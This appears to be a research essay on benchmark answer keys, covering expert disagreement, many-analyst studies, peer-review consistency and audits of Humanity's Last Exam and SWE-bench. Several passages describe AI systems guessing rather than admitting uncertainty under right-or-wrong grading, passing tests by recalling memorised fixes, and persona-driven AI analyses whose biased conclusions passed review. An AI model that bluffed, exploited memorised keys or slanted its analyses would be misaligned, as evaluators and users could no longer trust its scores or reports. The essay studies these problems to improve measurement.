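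A question about how important a result is could become "Will at least 100 papers cite this result within five years?", which a program could grade after five years. But citations also depend on fashion and the size of the field, so they measure importance only roughly.

### Whether the same evidence can support opposite conclusions

Kuhn's chemists disagreed without breaking any rule they shared. Some philosophers think at least one side must still have reasoned badly. They hold the uniqueness thesis. As the philosopher Richard Feldman explains in an interview with the University of Rochester, this is the view that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude to a claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspending judgement. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes allows more than one.

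Feldman gives the example of a detective who has equally strong evidence against two suspects and knows that only one of them is guilty. The detective should suspend judgement, because it would be unreasonable to believe either suspect guilty. Feldman also argues that if two people disagree because they start from different assumptions, each needs a reason to prefer their own assumptions once they know about the other's.

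Roger White, another defender of uniqueness, argued in 2005 that permissivism breaks the link between reasoning and truth. If the evidence allows a juror to conclude either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent, weighing it carefully seems no better than taking a pill that produces one belief or the other.

Permissivists such as Titelbaum and Kopec reply that, outside deductive logic, evidence often supports a claim only relative to a method of reasoning. For example, suppose an experimental result is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by four. A researcher who started at 50% ends at 80%, while one who started at 10% ends at 31%. They agree about the experiment and calculate correctly, but one now thinks the hypothesis is probably true and the other thinks it is probably false. A defender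 of uniqueness has to say that at least one of them started from an irrational probability, and some Bayesians do say this.

Titelbaum and Kopec answer White with an imaginary room of ten people who have the same evidence but reason differently. On every question, nine of them reach the true answer and one reaches the opposite. Who is wrong varies unpredictably, and each person is right 90% of the time. Each person therefore does much better by reasoning than by taking a pill that gives them an answer at random, which would be right 50% of the time, even though they know that someone else in the room has reached the opposite conclusion.

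The example also shows why disagreement still matters. Suppose one of the ten is 90% confident in a claim and then finds that a randomly chosen colleague rejects it. If the claim is true, the chance of picking the only dissenter among the other nine is 1/9. If it is false, all nine reject it. The new probability is therefore

(0.9 × 1/9) / (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.5

so the person should now suspend judgement.

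This seems a good answer to White's pill argument, but it doesn't show that permissivism is true. A defender of uniqueness can say that only one of the ten methods is rational, or that each person has slightly different evidence because they know how their own reasoning came out. Titelbaum and Kopec accept that both replies are available. They aim to show that permissivism doesn't have the bad consequences its critics expect.

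Another argument for permissivism is based on people's aims. Someone who cares most about believing truths may accept a claim sooner than someone who cares most about avoiding errors. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* (2018) discusses Thomas Kelly's version, in which two people have the same evidence about an election, but one gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and the other gives 60% because they weigh these aims differently.

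Horowitz argues that this doesn't work for degrees of belief, at least on the usual way of measuring their accuracy. The usual scoring rules are ones under which people always expect the best score from stating the probability they actually hold. Under one such rule, someone who thinks a claim has probability p but states q has an expected penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p. Other rules of this kind reward boldness or caution differently, but none gives someone who is 60% confident a reason to move to 70%.

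The argument from aims looks stronger for flat answers, which most benchmarks require. Suppose a true answer earns 1 point, a false one loses c points, and "not established" earns 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability p that the answer is true is above c/(1 + c). If two researchers have the same evidence and both put p at 0.7, the one with c = 1 should answer "yes" and the one with c = 4 should say "not established".

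Jackson and LaFore think that permissivists can win more easily by pointing to science. Permissivism needs only one example, and questions like the one about *Stegosaurus* seem to provide plenty. But this argument has a gap, because if the evidence doesn't decide between three hypotheses, Feldman can say that everyone should suspend judgement, just like the detective.

Test builders don't need to settle this dispute, because uniqueness would give them little support anyway. If the evidence makes a hypothesis 60% likely, then on Feldman's view the only justified attitude may be to suspend judgement, or to be 60% confident, and an answer key of "true" matches neither of these.

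### If every question has one true answer

A natural objection is that any well-posed question has exactly one true answer, and that experts disagree only because they don't know enough.

This objection is probably right for many questions. The functions of *Stegosaurus* plates are a matter of fact, and burning materials combine with oxygen whether or not an eighteenth-century chemist had reason to believe it. The objection is less convincing for questions about importance or what to study next, since people with different aims could know all the facts and still choose differently.

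Even where the objection is sound, a grader today can't use it to decide which answer to store. Suppose a benchmark has 100 two-answer questions on which experts are split 60 to 40, the majority is right on 60 of them, and the key follows the majority. A model that always gave the true answer would score 60%, while one that repeated the majority view would score 100%. The true answers exist, but no one can use them to improve the key until someone finds them, which took almost four centuries for Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres.

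The objection also doesn't apply to tasks with many valid solutions, such as finding a way to synthesize ibuprofen. Chemists who propose different routes aren't disagreeing, so learning more chemistry wouldn't lead them to a single answer. A chemist who knew everything about the drug would know more ways to make it.

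## How often competent researchers reach different answers

Researchers sometimes reach different answers to the same question even when they have the same evidence. The most direct way to find out how often this happens is a many-analyst study, in which the organisers give many teams the same dataset and question and compare their answers. Because the teams all use the same data, the differences must come mostly from how they analysed it.

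### Red cards in football

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players from the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues and the 3,147 referees who had officiated their matches over their careers.

The organisers expressed each team's result as an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A value of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect.

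The teams differed most visibly in which other facts they adjusted for, such as a player's position, height or league. Between them they used 21 different combinations.

The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was, since 19 of the 29 estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.5. The yes-or-no verdicts are misleading in another way, as four of the teams show:

| Team | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
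|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
| 14 | 1.21 | 0.97 to 1.46 | No |
| 11 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.49 | Yes |
| 27 | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

An estimate counts as significant if its interval excludes 1. Teams 11 and 14 have almost the same estimate, but only one of the two is significant. Team 10 found a tiny but significant effect. Team 27's estimate is the largest but is not significant, because the team's method left it very uncertain.

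After the teams had seen and discussed each other's work, 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a positive relationship and that its cause was unknown.

### Brain scans, immigration and blue tits

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people taken while they made risky decisions. All but one team had published this kind of research before. The teams had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

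No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams found support. Only 6% did for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% did for the remaining five. Across the nine hypotheses, an average of 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split.

The organisers also pooled the teams' brain maps, which record the strength of the evidence at each point before anyone decides what counts as active. The pooled maps supported four hypotheses, including three to which most teams had answered "no". These results don't quite contradict each other, because "no" meant only that a team had not found significant activity. But an answer key based on the majority would have marked "no" as correct for three hypotheses that the combined evidence supported.

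Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 (61%) rejected the hypothesis, 23 (26%) supported it, and 12 (13%) held that these data couldn't test it. (The article prints 28.5% for the second share, which seems to be a slip.)

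The teams produced estimates from 1,253 statistical models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the variation using the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and 107 decisions they had made. They could not explain about 95% of it, and concluded that they had found a "hidden universe" of variation between researchers.

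In reply, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. The survey had tens of thousands of respondents, so even a negligible effect could be statistically significant. Much of the unexplained variation may therefore be ordinary statistical error, which each team's confidence interval already covers.

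Nearly all the teams could have concluded from their results that immigration hardly changes support for social policies. They disagreed largely about what such small effects meant for the hypothesis. The share of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so researchers seem to have interpreted similar numbers differently.

In ecology, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, recruited 174 teams to study whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings and whether grass cover affects the number of *Eucalyptus* seedlings. On average, the blue tit estimates clearly showed less growth with more siblings, but individual estimates ranged from a strong effect to none, and a few were statistically significant in the opposite direction. The average estimate for *Eucalyptus* was close to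 zero, but about a third of the estimates were statistically significant in one direction or the other.

### A hundred published claims

The organisers of these studies may have picked questions on which they expected researchers to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and a large group of colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 papers from 2009 to 2018. They took one claim from each paper and had at least five researchers reanalyse the original data, for a total of 504 reanalyses.

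Of these, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the reanalysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half supported it for 80.

If every claim had the same 74% chance of support from each reanalyst, all five would agree about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that the disagreement is concentrated in some of the claims.

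Effect sizes agreed less well. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 for the originals. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured ones that gave smaller effects.

It is hard to say whether 74% is too high or too low for research in general. The organisers excluded papers whose results they couldn't reproduce and claims that were too ambiguous. The reanalysts had also read the original paper. All of this should increase agreement, but some reanalysts may have wanted to find something new, which could reduce it.

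### How much of the disagreement is error

Two teams may give different answers because one of them made a mistake, so disagreement alone doesn't show that both answers are acceptable. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found seven teams whose brain maps for two hypotheses showed the opposite pattern to the main group's. At least four of them had used a model that didn't separate the response to possible winnings from general activity during the task. In the immigration study, some teams' results and conclusions changed after the organisers found coding mistakes or code that didn't match the intended model.

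Researchers usually check for error by having analysts rate each other's methods, and the unusual results mostly don't come from the badly rated ones. In the football study, teams with higher ratings had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the others. In a second round, specialists looked for seven specific statistical problems, and their confidence in a method had almost no correlation with the size of its estimate. Gould and colleagues also found that peer ratings didn't explain the spread of results, and Aczel and colleagues saw no sign that poor statistics did.

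This is weaker evidence than it looks. If bad analyses give estimates that are too high as often as too low, their average will match that of good analyses, and ratings won't correlate with the estimates. The better test is whether highly rated analyses give results closer to each other. Silberzahn and colleagues found no such pattern, but according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, other researchers who re-examined the football study found that results became more similar as peers' confidence in the analyses rose. The two findings may differ because Silberzahn and colleagues used a measure of spread that gives little weight to extreme results.

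Reviewers also miss errors. The reviewers in Aczel and colleagues' study read descriptions of the analyses and results, so they could easily have missed a bug in the code.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show that a reviewer may be able to tell little from a report. They had AI agents with different personas analyse the same data, in subjects from political science to biology. The agents often came to opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. Even so, 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of human experts, and 86% passed review by an AI system.

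This could mean that the data allow opposite conclusions, since an analysis can be defensible even if somebody chose it for a bad reason. It could also mean that reviewers approve reports too readily, since a final report need not mention the analyses that an agent tried and dropped. Peer approval is therefore only moderate evidence that an answer belongs in the acceptable set.

### How much comes from a vague question

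The football question is ambiguous. It could be about whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether they get more than light-skinned players in the same position and league. A team that adjusts for position is answering a different question from one that doesn't. The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl found four readings of the question among the teams, and they attribute the spread in the results to this ambiguity.

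In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents built on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models analysed trading data from the New York Stock Exchange. On a question about trading volume, agents that measured it in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true if the traded shares became more expensive. Adding "in dollars" to the question would remove the disagreement.

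For some questions in this study, a single choice of this kind explained up to 95% of the variation between agents. But for the realised spread, a measure of what dealers earn on a trade after the price has moved, the most important choice explained only 14%.

Missing details in a published method can also lead to different results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents that tried to reproduce published results from an international survey. The data file used 999,996 to mark people who hadn't stated their household income, and the original paper didn't explain how to handle that value. This and three other undocumented choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents between runs. The original study's code showed how all four had been made, so a fuller description in the paper would have removed this source of variation.

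Critics of the immigration study also complained about its loosely worded hypothesis. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. This seems a fair defence of the experiment, but it also means the 61–26–13 split doesn't measure how often researchers disagree about a precise question.

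### What remains after tightening the question

Several studies have tried to make the question or the method more precise. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suspected that teams disagreed because they used different activity cutoffs and drew the borders of brain regions differently. They applied the same cutoff method and borders to every team's map, but the results varied about as much as before.

In Aczel and colleagues' project, the figures on effect sizes come from a second, narrower task. If the original paper had several results for a claim, the organisers gave instructions, such as which data to use, so that only one of those results matched. They left the statistical method open. Two-thirds of the estimates still fell outside the narrow margin.

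In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave AI agents three datasets, including the football one, and specified in advance which quantity to estimate. Separate runs still frequently disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The researchers then used an AI judge to screen out weak analyses. Among the analyses that passed, changing the agent's persona or underlying model still shifted the results systematically.

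This is probably the best evidence that defensible choices matter in their own right, because it addresses both vague questions and bad analyses. But the evidence depends on how strict the AI judge was, and Miao and colleagues' pass rates are a reason to be cautious about that.

We can't tell from these studies what percentage of the disagreement comes from error, vagueness or defensible choices. Some disagreement does seem to remain when the question is precise and the analysts are competent. In the human studies, the remaining disagreement is more often between "yes" and "not established" than between "yes" and "the opposite". A benchmark whose correct answer is "yes" would still mark "not established" wrong.

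### Where the answers converged

Aczel and colleagues found more agreement about experiments than about observational studies. Nearly half of the experimental claims were supported by every reanalyst, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. In an experiment, the researchers control the conditions and usually measure fewer variables, so analysts have fewer choices to make. This pattern comes only from exploratory analysis, but it fits the football and immigration studies, which were observational and left teams to decide which variables to adjust for.

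Teams also tend to agree when earlier research points clearly to an answer. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports on 38 analyses of brain data recorded with near-infrared light. For five of seven hypotheses about the whole group of participants, at least 80% of the teams agreed. Agreement was lower where earlier research was weak or inconsistent. Agreement can mean that an effect is strong enough to appear under any sensible analysis, but analysts may also stop looking for problems once they get the result they expected.

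The AI agents given the stock-market data agreed closely about the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell. Their estimates centred on a fall of 6.2% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points. The measure is well defined and the trend is large, so even the main choice in the analysis, whether to use logarithms, made little difference.

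Neither Breznau and colleagues nor Aczel and colleagues found that more experienced analysts agreed more with each other, although experience did matter in the near-infrared study.

Agreement doesn't prove that only one answer is acceptable. All 150 stock-market agents fitted a straight-line trend by the same standard method, and none used an approach based on relative changes that 58% of human teams chose in earlier work. People can share habits too. In the study of marital status and heart disease, the only two analysts who chose a particular type of model worked at the same institute.

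### Judging papers and grant applications

Researchers also disagree about which papers are good enough to publish. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each accepted only about 22.5% of the papers, so one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

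Two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers at random would disagree about 35% of them and agree about the other 65%. The observed agreement was 74%, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.74 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.26.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and that rerunning the review process would replace about half of the accepted papers. They also estimate that decisions would be more arbitrary if the conference were more selective.

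Part of the disagreement comes from turning a matter of degree into a yes-or-no decision, as with statistical significance. Two committees can have similar opinions of a borderline paper and still reach opposite results. But the reviewers' scores differed too. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that half of the variation in scores was subjective.

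They also counted the papers' citations in the following years. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but did correlate with them among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the conclusion matches the common experience that researchers agree more easily about serious flaws than about importance.

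Pier and colleagues found even lower agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications.

However, the agency had eventually funded all 25 applications, so none were really bad. When applications are close in quality, small differences in reviewers' standards can easily outweigh the differences between the applications. Reviewers would probably agree more about a set that included hopeless proposals, but that wouldn't help a funder choose between the good ones.

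## What a single answer key does to the scores

When an answer key lists only one of several defensible answers, how many marks models lose depends mainly on how evenly experts are split between those answers. The models' ranking can also change if some are better than others at predicting which answer the key's writers chose.

### The ceiling on a contested item

Suppose that 50% of experts answer a question with X, 30% with Y and 20% with Z. All three answers are defensible, and the key holds the choice of one expert picked at random. A model that always answers X matches the key half the time, which is the best possible result. A model that answers as experts do, giving X, Y and Z in the same proportions, matches it with probability

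0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

A human expert would also score 38% on items like this, so low expert scores on a benchmark don't always mean that its questions are too hard. If 30 of a test's 100 items were of this kind, a model's expected score would be at most 85%, even if it answered the other 70 correctly.

Benchmark builders can raise the highest possible score by using the experts' majority answer as the key. With enough experts voting, the key is always the most common answer, so a model that always gives that answer gets full marks, while a model that varies its answers in the same proportions as the experts gets 50%.

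Blind checks like GPQA's also favor X, the most common expert answer. If an item is kept only when two validators both match the key, a key of X survives 25% of the time, a key of Y 9% and a key of Z 4%. Among the surviving items, 78% have X as the key, 17% have Y and 5% have Z. A model that always answers X scores 78% on these items, while one that gives each answer as often as experts do scores 45%. The check widens the gap between them from 12 points to 33, although both models give only defensible answers.

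### How a better model can rank lower

Suppose a test has 70 settled items and 30 contested ones, and each contested item has three defensible answers. Model A gets 95% of the settled items right and spreads its answers to the contested items evenly across the three defensible ones. Model B gets 85% of the settled items right, but it gives the answer the key writers prefer on 70% of the contested items.

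| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the 70 settled items | 66.5 | 59.5 |
| Marks on the 30 contested items | 10 | 21 |
| Score with a single key | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Score if every defensible answer counts | 96.5 | at most 89.5 |

B wins by four points with the single key and loses by at least seven if every defensible answer counts. (B reaches 89.5 only if all nine of its contested answers that miss the key are defensible.)

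B overtakes A only if it matches the key on more than 17 of the 30 contested items, so disagreement among experts isn't enough to cause this reversal. If B matched the key on only a third of the contested items, as A does, A would lead by 76.5 to 69.5. That order would be right, though both scores would be too low.

A model could get good at predicting the key without becoming a better researcher. Its developers might have trained it on earlier questions by the same writers, or on textbooks from the writers' school of thought. It might also have seen the key itself.

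### Why a guess beats "either X or Y"

Sometimes the most accurate response is that the evidence supports X and Y equally well. In their grading prompt for HLE, Phan and colleagues instruct the model grader to mark a response wrong if there is any ambiguity, so "either X or Y" scores 0. Guessing one of the two earns half a mark on average if the key is equally likely to be X or Y.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a grader gives only 1 or 0, and gives 0 to a response that declines to answer, then declining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer always has a chance of being right, and a wrong answer scores 0, the same as declining. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than declining whenever the search fails.

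They propose to state a confidence target t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only if the probability p of being marked correct is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

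Suppose two models can both correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and split their probability equally between two answers on each of the other 40. One model responds "I don't know" to those 40, and the other guesses.

| Scoring rule | Honest model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 60 | 80 |
| t = 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| t = 0.75 | 60 | 20 |

Some human exams have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test builders to state the target in the instructions, because otherwise whether a cautious model or a bold one does best depends on a hidden penalty. They also want established tests such as SWE-bench to include the penalty. They argue that a separate test of honesty would do little while most prominent tests still reward guessing.

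This works well against bluffing on settled questions but less well on contested ones, because p is the probability of matching the key. On the item where experts split 50, 30 and 20, nobody can be more than 50% sure of matching one expert's choice. At t = 0.75, someone who knows the evidence thoroughly should therefore reply "I don't know", which misrepresents what they know. "X or Y, but not Z" would be more useful, but the proposal gives it no extra credit.

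Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of response. They note that a model can also express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking a question back, but their analysis doesn't cover these responses. It also doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on information the model doesn't have, such as a question about phones from someone who means landlines.

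### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE is the best-documented case of a major benchmark with a faulty answer key. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions and reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers conflicted with published evidence. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

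Phan and colleagues did their own check of questions in biology, chemistry and health and found that experts disagreed with the key on about 18%, compared with 15.4% for HLE as a whole. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

The 29% and 18% figures measure different things. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with the literature, while Phan and colleagues counted expert objections, and the two checks covered somewhat different subjects. Neither figure is strictly a rate of false answers, because a key can conflict with one published paper and agree with another, and an expert who disagrees with the key may be mistaken. The rise from 18% to 25% also shows that the rate of expert dissent depends heavily on the rule for counting it.

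The most thorough revision so far comes from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*. The team, from Alibaba and its Qwen model group, went through all 2,500 items in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale. Several AI models also attempted each item eight times, and in-house reviewers used both sources to decide whether the item was sound.
2. For faulty items that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose or combined them. The repairs had to preserve what the item was meant to test.

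The reviewers kept 668 items without changes, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. More than 668 of the original answers may have been right, because many revisions corrected only the rationale, which isn't scored, and "uncertain" means that the reviewers couldn't decide.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only items before and after the revision. In the table, "changed items" are those whose question or answer they revised, and the scores are percentages.

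| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

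(The identical original scores for Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max may be a copying mistake in the paper.)

We can estimate from these numbers how many items had a fault that affected scoring. If the total score rose only because of the changed items, their share of the test is the gain on all items divided by the gain on changed items. For Gemini 3 Pro this is 7.8/29.9, or 26%, and the figure is almost the same for most of the other models.

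About a quarter of the text-only test had a question or answer that needed changing. A flawless model that matched the original key on a fifth of those items, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would score about 79% on the original test. This is a rough ceiling, partly because it ignores faults among the uncertain items. But Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% is close enough to it that the model's remaining "errors" on the original HLE are weak evidence about what it can't do.

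The faulty items also made models look overconfident, because a model could be sure of a correct answer that was marked wrong under the answer key. The testers asked each model how confident it was and measured the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, known as calibration error. For GPT-5.2, calibration error on the changed items fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

The gains on changed items may be somewhat inflated. Reviewers could see where models' answers differed from the key, so they were more likely to notice a wrong key when the models disagreed with it than when the models made the same mistake as the question writer. The models also suggested some of the repairs, although human experts made the final decisions.

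### False answers and contested ones

Some of HLE's stored answers were plainly false. One physics item is about excitons, in which an electron is bound to the gap it left behind in a material. The original solution mixed up several different energies and arrived at a negative value for one that has to be positive. The corrected value is 0.5 electronvolts. In the standard model of an exciton in a flat material, the energy that binds it in its nth state is

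0.5 / (n − ½)²

which gives 2 electronvolts for the first state and 0.08 for the third, as in the revised answer. No competent physicist would defend the negative value once someone had pointed out the mistake.

One chemistry question asked which fatty molecule was attached to a cluster of three proteins, but the question itself gave wrong molecular masses, so no molecule fitted. With the right masses, the cluster weighs 101,553 daltons (the unit of molecular mass), and the three attached molecules weigh 1,501 daltons each, which matches cardiolipin.

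An item about speculative decoding is less clear. In this technique, a small language model drafts the next words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question is what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips draft and check with different routines, which round slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1. In theory, the chance of accepting a word is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it, and identical models give a ratio of 1.

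Zhai and colleagues classify the old answer as incorrect, which seems too harsh. The question describes a practical check, and an engineer who ran it on real hardware could well see a rate just below 1. The item looks underspecified, and adding "in theory" or "on a real chip" would settle which answer is correct. If it is underspecified, the revision replaced one defensible answer with another, and a model now loses the mark for giving the old answer instead of the new one.

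FutureHouse criticised a similar question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year, whose atoms last less than a thousandth of a second. That answer is right if "noble gas" means any element in group 18 of the periodic table and one short-lived atom counts as being present on Earth. But calculations suggest oganesson would be solid at room temperature, and someone who thinks the question is about gases found in nature should answer radon.

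Of the faulty answers that Zhai and colleagues could correct, far more were false than vague or incomplete. False answers made up 97% of the answer faults in biology and medicine and 89% in mathematics. These figures don't show that contested items are rare in HLE, because the reviewers put items with unresolved expert disagreement in the uncertain group and concentrated their repairs on subjects where they could verify an answer. In engineering and the humanities, most of the items that failed the first check were labeled "uncertain".

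The 689 uncertain items probably include many of HLE's contested questions, along with others that just need a rarer kind of specialist. Nobody has yet separated the two groups, so we can't tell from the audits what share of HLE has several acceptable answers.

### When tests reject working software

Coding benchmarks should avoid most of this problem, because a program can test whether a fix works without comparing it with a stored fix. But the people who write the tests can make them too specific.

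SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024 to correct faults in the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers had reviewed each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

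- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the problem description didn't mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

One problem asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types declared for variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation` because the programmer who originally fixed the problem happened to choose that name. A solution that does the same job under another name fails at the import, before the tests can check what it does. The tests therefore treat a task with many valid solutions as if it had a single answer.

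In another problem, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once in sympy, a mathematics package. The tests cover all three faults but the description covers only one, so models often fixed that one and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%.

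But some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests needed a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't require, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. This is a real version of Model B's advantage, since a model that remembers the original programmer's choices can pass where an equally good programmer without that memory fails.

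OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers flagged 249.

These faults could also raise scores, because some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The best model had already reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

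### Whether the ranking survives a faulty key

The best defence of a single answer key is that even a faulty key can rank systems in the right order. The classic evidence comes from research on search engines. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, studied tests run by the US standards institute NIST, in which human assessors decide which documents are relevant to each search topic. Assessors often disagree, so Voorhees checked whether using a different assessor's judgements would have changed the ranking of the systems.

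*26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), a seminar blog post about the study, explains that there were 48 topics, each with three sets of judgements. Choosing one set per topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys, or about 8 × 10²², and Voorhees sampled 100,000 of them. The keys differed substantially, but the rankings they produced were very highly correlated. Smaller studies early in search research had reached similar conclusions.

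The revised HLE also supports this reply. Across all items, the seven models rank in the same order before and after the revision, except that Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were originally tied. Someone who wanted only to rank the models would therefore have got almost the same result with the faulty key.

Random variation in the key does limited harm because it averages out over many items. Suppose Models A and B each have a one-in-three chance of matching the key on any contested item. On the 100-item test, luck would typically move the gap between them by about 3.7 percentage points, compared with A's real lead of 7. On a 1,000-item test with the same mix, the typical shift would be only about 1.2 points.

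But a larger test doesn't remove the advantage of a model that predicts the key writers' preferences. If B matches them on 70% of the contested items, it beats A by four points whether the test has 100 items or 100,000. Voorhees's result therefore carries over well when a key's faults are unrelated to which system gave the answer, but poorly when one system shares the key writers' habits or has seen their work.

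The changed HLE items show that faults can affect models unequally. On these items, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first after the revision, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from about 11 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 1.5 behind. The overall order held partly because the changed items were only a quarter of the test. The top two models were less than two points apart but gained almost the same amount, and GPT-5.2 started too far behind to catch up. On GPQA Diamond, where about seven questions separate the top models, a few faulty items could easily change the order.

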